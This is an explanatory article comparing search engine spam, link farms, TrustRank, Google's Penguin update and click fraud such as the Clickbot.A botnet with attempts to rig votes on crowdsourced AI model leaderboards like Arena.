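# Search Engine Spam and the Gaming of Crowdsourced AI Model Leaderboards

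## How do search engines and model leaderboards turn many small judgments into a ranking?

Search engine spam is anything people do to make a web page rank higher in search results than its value to searchers warrants. It is nearly as old as web search. A similar problem has reached the public leaderboards that rank AI models by the votes of anonymous users. On such a leaderboard, a user types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The operator combines millions of these picks into a ranking. Search engines and voting leaderboards both depend on small judgments by strangers, so anyone who wants a higher rank can either improve the product or tamper with the judgments.

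The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, a research collective, ran it at first and gave it a separate website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project later became a company called LMArena. On 28 January 2026, the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users. Its main leaderboard for written answers, the Text Arena, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes as of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

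### Links as weighted votes

Early search engines relied heavily on matching the words of a query to the words on a page. The page's owner controls those words, and could add popular search terms in the same colour as the background, so that search engines would read them but visitors would not see them. Brin and Page introduced Google, then a prototype at Stanford University, in their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They complained that companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit.

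Google's answer was to look for evidence outside the page. When one page links to another, somebody other than the target's owner has usually decided that the target is worth a visit. PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, counts each link as a vote and weights the vote by the importance of the page it comes from. A page with several outgoing links splits its influence equally among them. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then:

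PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here PR stands for PageRank, C(T1) is the number of links that leave page T1, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a "damping factor" that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. (Their paper prints the first term as 1 − d. The scores add up to one, as the paper intends, only with the division by N.)

The definition is circular because each page's score depends on the scores of other pages. A computer therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Brin and Page needed a few hours on a medium-sized workstation to do this for 26 million pages. They also described the result using a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's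 PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

For example, suppose a web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. The formula gives A a score of 0.39, B 0.21 and C 0.40. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page. B receives only half of the score A passes on, because A also links to C.

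Brin and Page suggested that a variant of PageRank, in which the bored surfer always restarts from one chosen page or group of pages, could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. PageRank has changed a great deal since, but Google still lists it among its core ranking systems.

### Clicks as a second kind of evidence

Only people who run websites can make links, but searchers also provide evidence through the results they click and what they do next. The U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Google over its search monopoly, published a Google engineer's account of three fundamental signals Google uses to judge a page's relevance: links from other pages, the words on the page, and clicks. "Clicks" historically meant how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results. A quick return suggests that the user didn't find what they wanted.

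Navboost is one of the systems that use this evidence. In testimony quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, Google engineer Eric Lehman described it as a giant table of how many clicks each page received for each query. Google trains it on 13 months of user data. In its remedies ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google uses data about its users at every step of search, from choosing which pages to visit and how often, to ranking the results.

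The ruling quotes an internal Google document describing each search as feedback that one result is better than another. An arena vote has the same form, but searchers never state their preference. Google infers it from behaviour, and people click on a result for many reasons, including a lurid headline. According to another document from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what makes a search useful.

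### How a battle works

Arena calls one comparison a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) and its other help pages set out the procedure:

1. The user types a prompt.
2. Arena picks two models and shows both answers without the models' names.
3. The user votes for one answer, declares a tie or declines to vote. Before voting, the user can also send follow-up prompts to the same pair.
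4. Arena reveals the names.
5. If the user carries on, Arena picks a new pair.

Arena counts a vote towards the ranking only if the user cast it before the models were named. According to its *FAQ*, Arena invites everyone to vote as often as they like. Publicly available models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one model in every battle must be public, but the other may be an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a code name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, and usually gets more.

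Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who did not set out to compare models. It collects these votes by inserting battles between two models into ordinary conversations with a single model. The votes favoured the answer on the left, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a statistical correction for this bias.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena first scored models with a running version of the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It later switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which a computer fits to all the votes together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the scale that Arena uses. If model A has score R(A) and model B has score R(B), the predicted chance that A wins a battle between them is:

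P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predictions, because only the differences between scores matter. To find the scores, the computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

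The Bradley-Terry formula somewhat resembles PageRank, since in both systems every score depends on other scores. But PageRank gives more weight to important voters, while Bradley-Terry has no term for the voter. A careful expert therefore has the same influence on the result as someone who clicks at random, unless Arena discards one of their votes beforehand.

The gaps between leading models are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. To convert this into points, the formula takes the odds of 0.58 to 0.42, or 1.38 to one. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 56 points. Over nineteen places, that averages roughly three points per place. A gain of three points lifts a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50%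 to about 50.4%.

The top scores were just as close in November 2026. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the fifteenth model had 1,493, which implies that the leader would win about 55% of battles between the two. Ten more points would have tied the fifteenth model with the seventh.

Chance alone can produce shifts of this size. If a model has played in 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents whose scores are known exactly, its measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points on Arena's scale. After 10,000 battles, the error is still about 3.5 points on that scale. Arena publishes a margin of error with its scores, but as Hays and colleagues point out, it did not allow ties in rank when they wrote. Readers who look only at the ranks therefore see a firm order even where the votes are barely enough to distinguish the models.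 This also makes cheating easier, because near the top, a bias too small for any single user to notice is enough to raise a model several places.

### Why people try to cheat

Most of the people whose judgments feed these rankings are unpaid, and nobody has checked who they are. The rankings are public, and a high place is worth money. A page near the top of Google's results gets visitors, and its owner can sell to them or show them advertisements. Min and colleagues say a high rank brings a model developer substantial promotional benefits, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as a sign of quality. Arena also has a growing business selling evaluations to the developers it ranks. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that this business reached $30 million in annualised revenue within four months of Arena's first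 paid product.

A rank's influence on people choosing a model is less clear. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Participants deeply distrusted the rankings, yet still used them as a rough guide. With only eight participants, recruited through one university and their contacts, the study cannot show how investors or corporate buyers behave. Still, developers need only believe that a high rank benefits them to be tempted to cheat.

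Under Goodhart's law, in the form that Sadeghi and colleagues apply to leaderboards, a metric can lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it. Links were good evidence of a page's importance while people made them for their readers, but once Google ranked pages by links, people had a reason to make them to influence the rankings. This can happen without fraud. If a developer trains a model to write in the style voters like, its score may rise faster than its quality even though real users are casting honest votes.

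Fraud often takes the form of a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants. The attacker might set up a thousand websites that all link to the same page, or open a thousand accounts on an arena and vote for the same model from each. The attack threatens any system that counts participants without checking who they are. PageRank's weighting gives some protection, because a link from a page that nobody else links to adds little. The Bradley-Terry formula gives none, so Arena has to find and remove false votes before it fits the scores. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

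### Where the two systems differ

What worked against search spam may not work on an arena, or may work better there. Four differences matter most:

- Google's systems sort hundreds of billions of webpages from many millions of sites, whose owners are often unknown and can abandon one site for another. The 427 models in the Text Arena come from a few dozen developers, nearly all of them known by name. Arena could, at least in principle, deal with each of them individually, and a developer caught cheating has a reputation to lose.
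- A web page is open to view. A spammer knows exactly which page to promote, and the search engine can inspect the page and the links that lead to it. Arena hides the name of the model until after the vote, so a dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer.
- A link stays in place until somebody takes it down. Google can return to it months later and judge it again in the light of whatever else the same site has linked to. A vote happens once. It leaves a record of the prompt, the answers and the account, and Arena can delete it and recalculate the scores, but the vote itself will never yield fresh evidence.
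- Links and clicks are proxies, from which Google computes an estimate of what searchers want. Arena asks users directly which answer they prefer. There is thus less room for a developer to exploit the difference between the measure and the users' wishes, and it is harder to say that a developer who pleases voters has done anything wrong. What remains is the difference between the answer a user prefers on a quick reading and the answer that is correct, or that would have served the user better.

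## How did link farms work, and what reduced their effect?

A link farm is a set of pages that somebody creates or recruits to link to a target page and raise its rank. Farms use a great many pages because, under PageRank, a link from an obscure page is worth very little. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005) reported that farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but were now very common because domain names and web hosting had become so cheap. The paper estimated that 10–15% of the content on the web was spam, based on three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003, each with fewer than 800 pages or sites.

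### The arithmetic of a farm

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) showed in *Link Spam Alliances* that a link farm's target page gets the highest score when every supporting page links only to the target and the target links only to supporting pages.

Suppose the farm has k supporting pages and receives no links from outside. N is again the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor (d in the PageRank formula above). Call the target's score p0 and the score of each supporting page p1. A supporting page receives the small amount that every page gets from the random jump, plus an equal share of what the target passes on:

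p1 = (1 − c)/N + c × p0/k

The target receives the same small amount, plus what all k supporting pages pass on:

p0 = (1 − c)/N + c × k × p1

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

p0 = (1 − c)/N + ck(1 − c)/N + c² × p0

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − c² gives the target's score:

p0 = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / (N(1 − c²))

With c at 0.85 and 1,000 supporting pages, this comes to about 460/N. If the scores of all pages on the web add up to one, the average page scores 1/N, so the target scores about 460 times the average without any links from outside the farm.

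If the target doesn't link back to the supporting pages, the division by 1 − c² drops out and the score is only about 128/N. The links back multiply the score by 3.6 because a random surfer who follows a link from the target stays inside the farm, landing on a supporting page whose only link leads back to the target.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a page can often raise its PageRank three- to fourfold by exchanging links with one partner, as long as neither links anywhere else.

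Links from outside help a farm much more than links from its own pages. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula, if an outside page has 1,000 times the average score and 50 outgoing links, one of those links helps the target as much as 133 extra supporting pages. This explains why spammers worked so hard to get links from established sites.

Spammers can also gain by linking their farms together. Suppose two spammers each own a farm of 1,000 pages. They remove the links from their targets to their supporting pages and link the two targets to each other instead. Each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N. The total score of the two farms stays the same, but less of it sits on supporting pages, which don't need to be found. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also modelled ten farms of different sizes. If every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest gained the most, but if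 the targets linked in a ring, the owner of the largest farm would have done better alone. The researchers believed that spammers already used all of these structures widely.

### Why free pages are the root weakness

All of an isolated farm's score comes from the random jump, which gives every page (1 − c)/N. With c at 0.85, a page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N. A farm of a thousand such pages passes most of their score to one target page, which raises the target's score 851-fold, from 0.15/N to 128/N. Links from the target back to the farm pages multiply that score by another 3.6.

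Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed removing the smaller of these two effects by scoring a page on the chance that the surfer reaches it before getting bored for the first time. This score doesn't depend on what the surfer does after arriving, so a page cannot raise its own score by changing its outgoing links. But the surfer may still start on any of the farm's thousand pages, so the 851-fold gain remains. Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that a search engine can limit this gain by giving new pages a smaller share of the random jumps.

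Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that PageRank shares this weakness with every symmetric ranking, meaning any ranking that depends only on the pattern of links and not on the pages' names. No symmetric ranking can guarantee that inventing extra participants never improves someone's place. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, explains that this is true even if each cheat can add only one fake. The theorem does not mean that every page can always gain by adding a fake.

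Some rankings fall outside the theorem because they measure trust outward from a particular participant. Loiseau gives two examples. The first scores each participant by how much trust can flow to them through the network from the starting point. Fake identities cannot raise a cheat's own score in this ranking, but they may still improve the cheat's rank. In the second, PathRank, they can do neither.

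Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*. In their model, a spammer needs money or effort to take over existing pages but can create new ones freely. If a spammer copied the entire web, page by page and link by link, there would be two identical webs with no links between them. An algorithm that uses only links cannot distinguish the original from the copy. At least one of the two must receive half or more of the total score. If that is the copy, the spammer holds at least half of the total score without having taken over any real pages.

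Nobody can copy the whole web in practice, but the argument shows that to defend itself, a search engine must either know from some source other than links that certain pages are genuine, or make new pages expensive to create. Registering domains and hosting websites, however, had only become cheaper.

### Comments, paid links and blog networks

Search engines could recognise the crudest farms because a program that generates thousands of pages tends to give them all the same number of links. Spammers therefore also wanted links from real websites, and the easiest to get were on sites where anyone could post. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers leaving friendly comments on blogs, message boards and guest books that included a link to a site such as a casino. They also describe "honey pots", pages that attract honest links by offering something useful, such as copies of technical manuals,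 and pass the benefit to spam pages through hidden links.

Spammers also used expired domains. When the owner of a website lets its name lapse, links to it from other sites remain for some time, and a spammer who buys the name inherits them. Operators of private blog networks turned this into a business. Each operator controls many websites that look like independent blogs, often on expired domains, and sells links from them. Operators commonly spread the sites over different hosting companies and give them different designs. Such a network costs more than a simple farm but is harder to detect.

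The simplest way to get a link from a genuine site is to pay its owner. A paid link looks the same as one given freely, and a search engine has no record of the payment.

The best-known case involved J.C. Penney, an American department store chain. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that Penney had ranked first on Google for months in searches as varied as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search specialist consulted by the newspaper found 2,015 pages that linked phrases such as "casual dresses" and "little black dress" to Penney's site. Many of these pages were on websites unrelated to clothes. Penney denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants.

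After the newspaper showed Google its evidence, Google lowered Penney's rankings by hand. For "Samsonite carry on luggage", Penney fell from first place to 71st in about two hours. Google therefore had an effective penalty, but it had lacked a reliable way to notice the links, even though they benefited a household name on some of the most valuable searches in retail.

### Spreading trust from a few known sites

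*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a defence against link farms based on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. If a human expert picks out some good sites, the pages those sites link to are probably good too, though this becomes less certain with each further link.

TrustRank is the variant of PageRank that Brin and Page had suggested, in which the bored surfer always restarts from a chosen set of pages, called "seeds". Only the seeds can receive a score without links from other pages, so a new farm with no links from outside gets no score, however many pages it has.

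The researchers tested the method on AltaVista's full index from August 2003, which they grouped into about 31 million sites. They wanted seeds from which the surfer could reach as much of the web as possible, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed. Many of the highest-scoring candidates were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory and all its outgoing links. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major directory. They examined the best 1,250 by hand and accepted only 178, each controlled by an identifiable organisation such as a company, university or government body.

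To see how well the scores separated good sites from spam, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first group contained only 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group and managed to classify 748 of the 1,000, 135 of them as spam. They then ranked the same web by TrustRank and divided it into groups of the same sizes.

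| | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a score from the random jump | Every site | 178 hand-picked sites |
| Spam near the top | Almost 20% of the second group | Virtually none in the first five groups |
| Where spam was common | About 50% in the ninth and tenth groups | Mostly lower groups, for example 31% of the eleventh |

Spam sites in the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average. The percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 50 usable sites and one of the authors did all the classifying. Still, the difference is large near the top, where searchers look.

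Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later used the comparison to detect farms. They calculated how much PageRank a site loses when the random jump leads only to known good pages. An isolated farm loses all of it. They flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites this way, and roughly 95% of those flagged were targets of very large farms.

TrustRank can disadvantage honest sites. More than 13 million of the sites in the experiment had no incoming links, so trust could not reach them, although they already ranked near the bottom under PageRank. A good new site looks the same as a new spam site until a trusted site links to it. Trust also concentrates around the seeds. If the random surfer restarts 15% of the time, always from the same page, that page receives at least 15% of all the rank on the web, whatever its merits. Farach-Colton and colleagues proposed calculating a separate ranking from each of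 several trusted pages, giving every page its lowest score, and rescaling the results. They proved that this reduces the distortion on webs where the surfer's random walk quickly approaches its long-run distribution, while keeping much of the resistance to spam.

TrustRank also made links from trusted sites more valuable to spammers. One comment on an unmoderated message board that a seed site linked to could bring in more trust than any number of new pages. Because TrustRank removed the advantage of creating pages for free, spammers had to look for good sites whose owners were careless or willing to sell.

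### A tag for links that should not count

In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN announced that they would support "nofollow", a tag that tells search engines not to count a link as a recommendation. Blogging software could add it automatically to every link in a comment. The link would still work for readers, but its author would gain no PageRank.

The nofollow tag protected rankings much better than it protected blogs. Programs can post comments with almost no effort, so spammers had little reason to check whether each blog used the tag. Some blogs didn't use it, and a few readers might click the spam links even on blogs that did. Fourteen years later, Search Engine Roundtable ran a headline stating that nofollow "Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments". The tag also hurt honest commenters, because search engines ignored their good links.

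Website owners also used the tag in a way Google had not intended. A page divides its influence among its outgoing links, so owners tagged links to pages such as their privacy policy to send more PageRank to the pages that made money. In 2009 Google disclosed that it had closed this loophole. If a page had ten links and its owner tagged five, each untagged link now passed on a tenth of the page's influence instead of a fifth, and the tagged links' share was lost.

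Google also asked website owners to tag paid links. Advertisers could still buy links to attract visitors, as long as the links did not affect rankings. In 2019 Google added two more specific tags, "sponsored" for paid links and "ugc" for links in user-generated content, and began to treat all three tags as hints that it could disregard. But sellers whose customers wanted a better rank had a strong incentive to leave out the tag, so Google needed a way to deal with those who did.

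### Penalties and the Penguin update

Google's reviewers could take a "manual action" against a site that broke its rules, lowering its rank or removing it from the results. The owner then had to clean up the site and ask Google to reconsider. In March 2012 Google removed most of the sites in a private blog network called BuildMyRank, and the business closed. A single decision could wipe out an operator's investment, but reviewers had to find each network first. In 2004, Gyöngyi and colleagues had described this kind of manual work as very expensive and slow.

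On 24 April 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an algorithm that automatically lowered the rank of sites that appeared to have manipulated their links. Google estimated that it would noticeably affect about 3.1% of searches in English. A site that bought links could now rank lower than it would have without them.

Many sites had accumulated bad links over years, sometimes through consultants who no longer worked for them. Site owners wrote to the people who ran the linking sites and asked them to take the links down. In October 2012 Google released a "disavow" tool, which let owners list links they wanted Google to ignore. But Google ran Penguin only from time to time, and a site that had cleaned up its links could not recover until the next run. After the run of October 2014, owners had to wait almost two years for another.

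In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system, where it runs continuously. Penguin had previously demoted sites that benefited from spam links, but it now discounts the links so that they no longer help the site, without otherwise lowering its ranking.

### Why ignoring bad links can work better than punishing them

Anyone can link to any website, so if bad links lower a site's rank, a business can buy bad links that point to a competitor's site. People in the search industry call this "negative SEO", where SEO stands for search engine optimisation, the work of improving a site's place in search results. A link farm too crude to raise a site's rank is ideal for this purpose, because the attacker wants Google to notice it.

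When a thousand suspicious links point to a shop's site, a search engine cannot easily determine whether the owner or a rival bought them, because the links are the same in both cases. The disavow tool gave victims some protection, but they had to monitor their incoming links and identify the bad ones, and small businesses often lacked the time and knowledge to do so. It is uncertain how often rivals succeeded in harming a site this way, partly because owners whose sites lost rank for other reasons may prefer to blame a rival.

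Discounting solves this problem. If Google ignores a bad link, the link can't hurt the victim, and the attacker who paid for it has wasted money. Mistakes also do less damage, because an honest site that receives a few odd-looking links loses only the benefit of those links.

However, discounting deters spammers less than demotion does. If a spammer buys 1,000 links at $1 each, and each undetected link brings in $4, Google could detect and ignore 70% of them and the spammer would still make a profit of $200. Google would have to catch more than 75% to make the purchase unprofitable. Demotion could deter the same spammer at a much lower detection rate, because the site would also lose all its legitimate traffic, but Google would need to know who was responsible for the links.

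This may explain why Google kept both the algorithm and human reviewers. An algorithm that handles billions of links can ignore suspicious ones without deciding who made them. Before imposing a penalty, human reviewers can look for evidence that a site's owner is responsible, such as openly selling links. They may still be wrong, but they handle few enough cases that owners can appeal.

### Google's approach in 2025 and 2026

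Google has continued to move towards discounting spam links. Its *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) announced an algorithm that was better at "identifying and nullifying link spam" in several languages. But Google (2021) warned that it might still take manual or algorithmic action against sites that took part in link schemes or failed to tag commercial links. The announcement dealt largely with affiliate links, sponsored posts and guest posts. These appear on real websites with real readers, so they are much harder to distinguish from ordinary publishing than a link farm's empty pages.

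Google now uses an AI system called SpamBrain to detect spam, and updates it from time to time to catch new types. For most kinds of spam, Google says a site may recover if its systems detect over a period of months that the site complies with the rules. But after a link spam update, it warns that changes might not help. Removing bad links that Google already ignores does not restore the undeserved advantage they gave the site.

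The spam policy in force in March 2025 still provided for both responses. Google described automated detection backed by human review, which could lead to a manual action, and warned that offending sites might rank lower or not appear at all. Google now sees no need to punish comment spam, the oldest form of link spam on other people's sites. According to a January 2026 entry in Search Engine Roundtable's *Search & Web SEO Spam* section, Google's position is that these links have no effect on search, but people still post them and website owners still have to delete them.

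On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam rules, including those against link spam and "inauthentic mentions", also apply to the AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. By August 2026, Google had added attempts to manipulate these answers to its definition of spam.

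## How did click fraud and fake clicks work, and how were they contained?

People fake clicks for two purposes. In click fraud, someone clicks on an advertisement with no interest in the product, and the advertiser has to pay for the click. In click manipulation, someone clicks on an ordinary search result so that the search engine will rank the page higher. The same software can do both, but the victims differ. An advertiser can question the bill and get the money back, whereas click manipulation can lift a poor page above a better one without billing anyone.

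### Who gains from a fake click on an advertisement

Google began selling AdWords advertisements in 2000 and at first charged advertisers each time it showed their ads. In February 2002 it started charging per click. Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined Google's defences against fake clicks for a lawsuit in 2006. His *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* gives the example of an accounting firm that offers up to $10 a click to appear beside searches for "tax return". A rival who clicks on the ad 50 times could cost the firm $500. Once the clicks use up the firm's budget, its ad disappears and the rival has the remaining customers to itself.

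In March 2003 Google launched AdSense, which places advertisements on other people's websites and gives each site's owner a share of what the advertisers pay. Owners could therefore earn money by clicking the advertisements on their own pages. According to Tuzhilin, most invalid clicks on Google's network involved small sites such as blogs, whose owners had signed up online and had no reputation to protect. Some people also clicked advertisements on a competitor's pages to get the competitor into trouble with Google, much as others bought bad links for a rival's site.

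Hundreds of clicks from one computer are easy to spot because they share an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Fraudsters therefore needed many addresses. Google's *A new case study on botnet-based click fraud* (2007) lists two ways to get them: hiring low-cost workers to click all day, and using botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. "Pay-to-click" websites paid members of the public a tiny share of the proceeds to click where they were told, using ordinary browsers.

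### Clickbot.A

The best-documented botnet of this kind is Clickbot.A, which spread from about 100 computers in mid-May 2006 to more than 100,000 a month later. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* (Daswani and Stoppelman, 2007) describes how Google's investigators analyzed it.

The operator exploited the way large search engines share their advertisements. A large engine supplies advertisements to smaller engines, which keep part of the revenue and may pass the advertisements on to even smaller partners. The operator set up "doorway sites" that posed as tiny search engines, and applied by hand for many partner accounts. Each infected computer then repeated the same routine, at one stage every 15 minutes:

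1. It asked the operator's server for a doorway site and a search term.
2. It ran the search on the doorway site and chose a result at random.
3. It asked the server for permission to click. The server refused if that IP address had already made 20 clicks.
4. The click passed through a redirecting page, which concealed the doorway site, and often ended at a genuine small search engine showing a larger engine's advertisements.
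5. The program clicked on a random link there. If the link was an advertisement, the advertiser paid and the operator hoped to collect a share.

The program ran inside Internet Explorer, so its requests looked like those of a normal user. In May 2006, 17 of 24 virus scanners did not detect it. Owners of infected computers had little reason to remove it, because a click every 15 minutes did not noticeably slow their machines.

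Daswani and Stoppelman estimated the most that the attack could have cost through Google's advertisements. They assumed that 100,000 computers made 20 clicks each, that one click in ten led to a page with Google advertisements, that the program then clicked on one of them half the time, and that each such click cost $0.50:

100,000 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

This comes to 50 cents per infected computer, and the operator would have received only part of it. Both researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in making the attack look small and kept the true figure secret. But they assumed a higher cost per click and a higher chance of clicking on a Google advertisement than in the actual attack. The estimate leaves out whatever the operator earned from other companies.

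The limit of 20 clicks made the botnet hard to notice, but each computer earned almost nothing. The operator could have earned more by raising the limit, at a greater risk of detection. Spreading a small number of clicks across many search engines avoided this problem, but each engine required new accounts. Investigators could trace those accounts through the identification numbers in each chain of requests and find out who was due to be paid.

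The operator of Clickbot.A was also careless. A security researcher got into the botnet's control panel because it had no password, and the source code was in a backup file on a public web server. Google marked every click that fitted the pattern as invalid, but this success is weak evidence of how it would have done against a more careful operator.

### A settlement, and a crime without an exact definition

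Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, a Texarkana company, sued Google on behalf of advertisers who said it had charged them for fraudulent clicks. An Arkansas judge approved a $90 million settlement in July 2006, according to CBS News' *Google Settles Fraud Case For $90M*. Google did not admit liability. The lawyers received $30 million in cash, and the advertisers received up to $60 million in credits. *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement* (Boulton, 2006) notes that advertisers could spend the credits only on more advertising with Google.

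Overlawyered's *Click here for fees* (2006) quotes an Associated Press calculation that the credits amounted to $3.80 for every $1,000 an advertiser had spent over four and a half years. CBS News gave a figure of $4.50, but $60 million in credits divided by $15.7 billion in advertising revenue gives about $3.80. Neither figure measures the amount of fraud, because the two sides negotiated the sum. Small advertisers objected that they could not afford to prove their losses, but 19 of Google's 20 largest advertisers accepted the deal.

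Tuzhilin was asked to judge whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable, and he concluded that they were. But he also argued that nobody can define an invalid click in a way that a computer can apply to every case. The usual definitions depend on intent. If a shopper clicks on an advertisement, looks at another shop and returns ten seconds later to click again, the second click may well be genuine. If the second click comes after a quarter of a second, the shopper has had no time to reconsider and probably double-clicked out of habit. Google has to draw a line somewhere between the two, but no fact about the click determines whether the line belongs at half a second or at 1.1 seconds.

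Google could write working rules without an exact definition, but it could not publish them, because fraudsters would learn how to avoid them. Advertisers therefore could not check why they had paid for a particular click. Tuzhilin called this the fundamental problem of charging by the click. Google also earned money from clicks it failed to reject, which made the problem worse. Until March 2005, it charged advertisers for both clicks in a double-click, and Tuzhilin could not see why it had taken so long to stop. Stopping noticeably reduced Google's revenue.

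The lack of a definition also undermines estimates of how common click fraud is, since detection companies and search engines may disagree about which clicks to count. Tuzhilin described the published rates as "guesstimates at best". Click Forensics, which sold click-fraud detection and for which Tuzhilin had once consulted, put the rate at more than 16% of clicks on search advertisements in the last quarter of 2007. Detection companies gain customers if the problem looks large, but search engines can lose them.

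### Filters, reviews and refunds

Google's first layer of defence was a set of automatic filters that examined clicks shortly after they arrived. Google had three filters in February 2002 and added more from the summer of 2003. Most were simple rules, such as discarding the second half of a double-click. Others looked for unusual behaviour. For example, if people normally click on an advertisement four times a week, somebody who clicks 100 times is suspect.

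Tuzhilin was surprised that such simple filters seemed to work. He suggested that most attacks were simple too, and that one filter often caught what another missed. When Google added a new filter, the existing ones were already catching all but 2–3% of the clicks it could catch. This might mean that very little fraud was getting through, or that Google's engineers kept thinking of similar filters, all of which missed the same sophisticated attacks.

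The second layer worked more slowly. From late 2005, automatic alerts searched longer periods and more kinds of data. Google could make these alerts more sensitive than the filters because they sent suspicious cases to human reviewers instead of discarding clicks. In one case, an alert caught a loosely coordinated attack on a single advertiser, from several IP addresses, that the filters had missed. Another system, launched in summer 2005, warned or expelled website owners whose advertisements attracted suspicious clicks. About two dozen people did the reviews and similar work, and Tuzhilin worried that they would not keep up with the growing number of complaints.

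Google refunded advertisers for some of the invalid clicks that its filters and reviewers missed. If reviewers could not decide whether clicks were valid, Google credited the advertiser. When it expelled a website owner, it refunded all the clicks from that site over a certain period, including the genuine ones. It also tried to investigate suspicious owners before paying them.

Tuzhilin had no error rates for the system as a whole because Google had never assembled a sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid, although he thought it could have. He relied on indirect evidence, much of it from Google's own staff. For example, complaints had risen sharply since late 2004 while the number of refunds had hardly changed. Better filters would explain this, but so would nervous advertisers or a stricter refund policy. Tuzhilin ruled out a stricter policy after watching the reviewers work, but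 he still wrote that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist.

### Why advertisers could recover from fraud

It was acceptable for Google to learn from its mistakes because it could refund false charges, even weeks later. Tuzhilin pointed out that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before improving a defence against terrorism, because the damage is permanent. Daswani and Stoppelman saw a case for leaving a click-fraud botnet running for a while. If investigators shut down its server, the operator could switch to another, but if they could recognise the fake clicks, they could credit advertisers immediately and keep watching the botnet.

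Advertisers also had a reason to look for fraud and some of the data needed to find it. Google could see a visitor's clicks across many websites, but often only the advertiser could see what the visitor did after reaching its site. If a thousand visitors from one blog left immediately and bought nothing, the advertiser could complain or stop advertising there. This check did not depend on Google's honesty or its filters, but it was imperfect because Google reported invalid clicks only as totals, normally by the day, and small businesses had little time to study them.

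Advertisers want clicks to lead to sales, and a sale is much better evidence of real interest than a click, because a fraudster can click for free but has to pay for a purchase. Google's filters did not use sales data in 2006, because many advertisers did not share it and most purchases came too late for filters that had to decide quickly. But Google did compare sales and similar actions per advertising dollar on its partners' sites with those on its own site. The partners' results were not significantly lower, even though their sites were more affected by invalid clicks.

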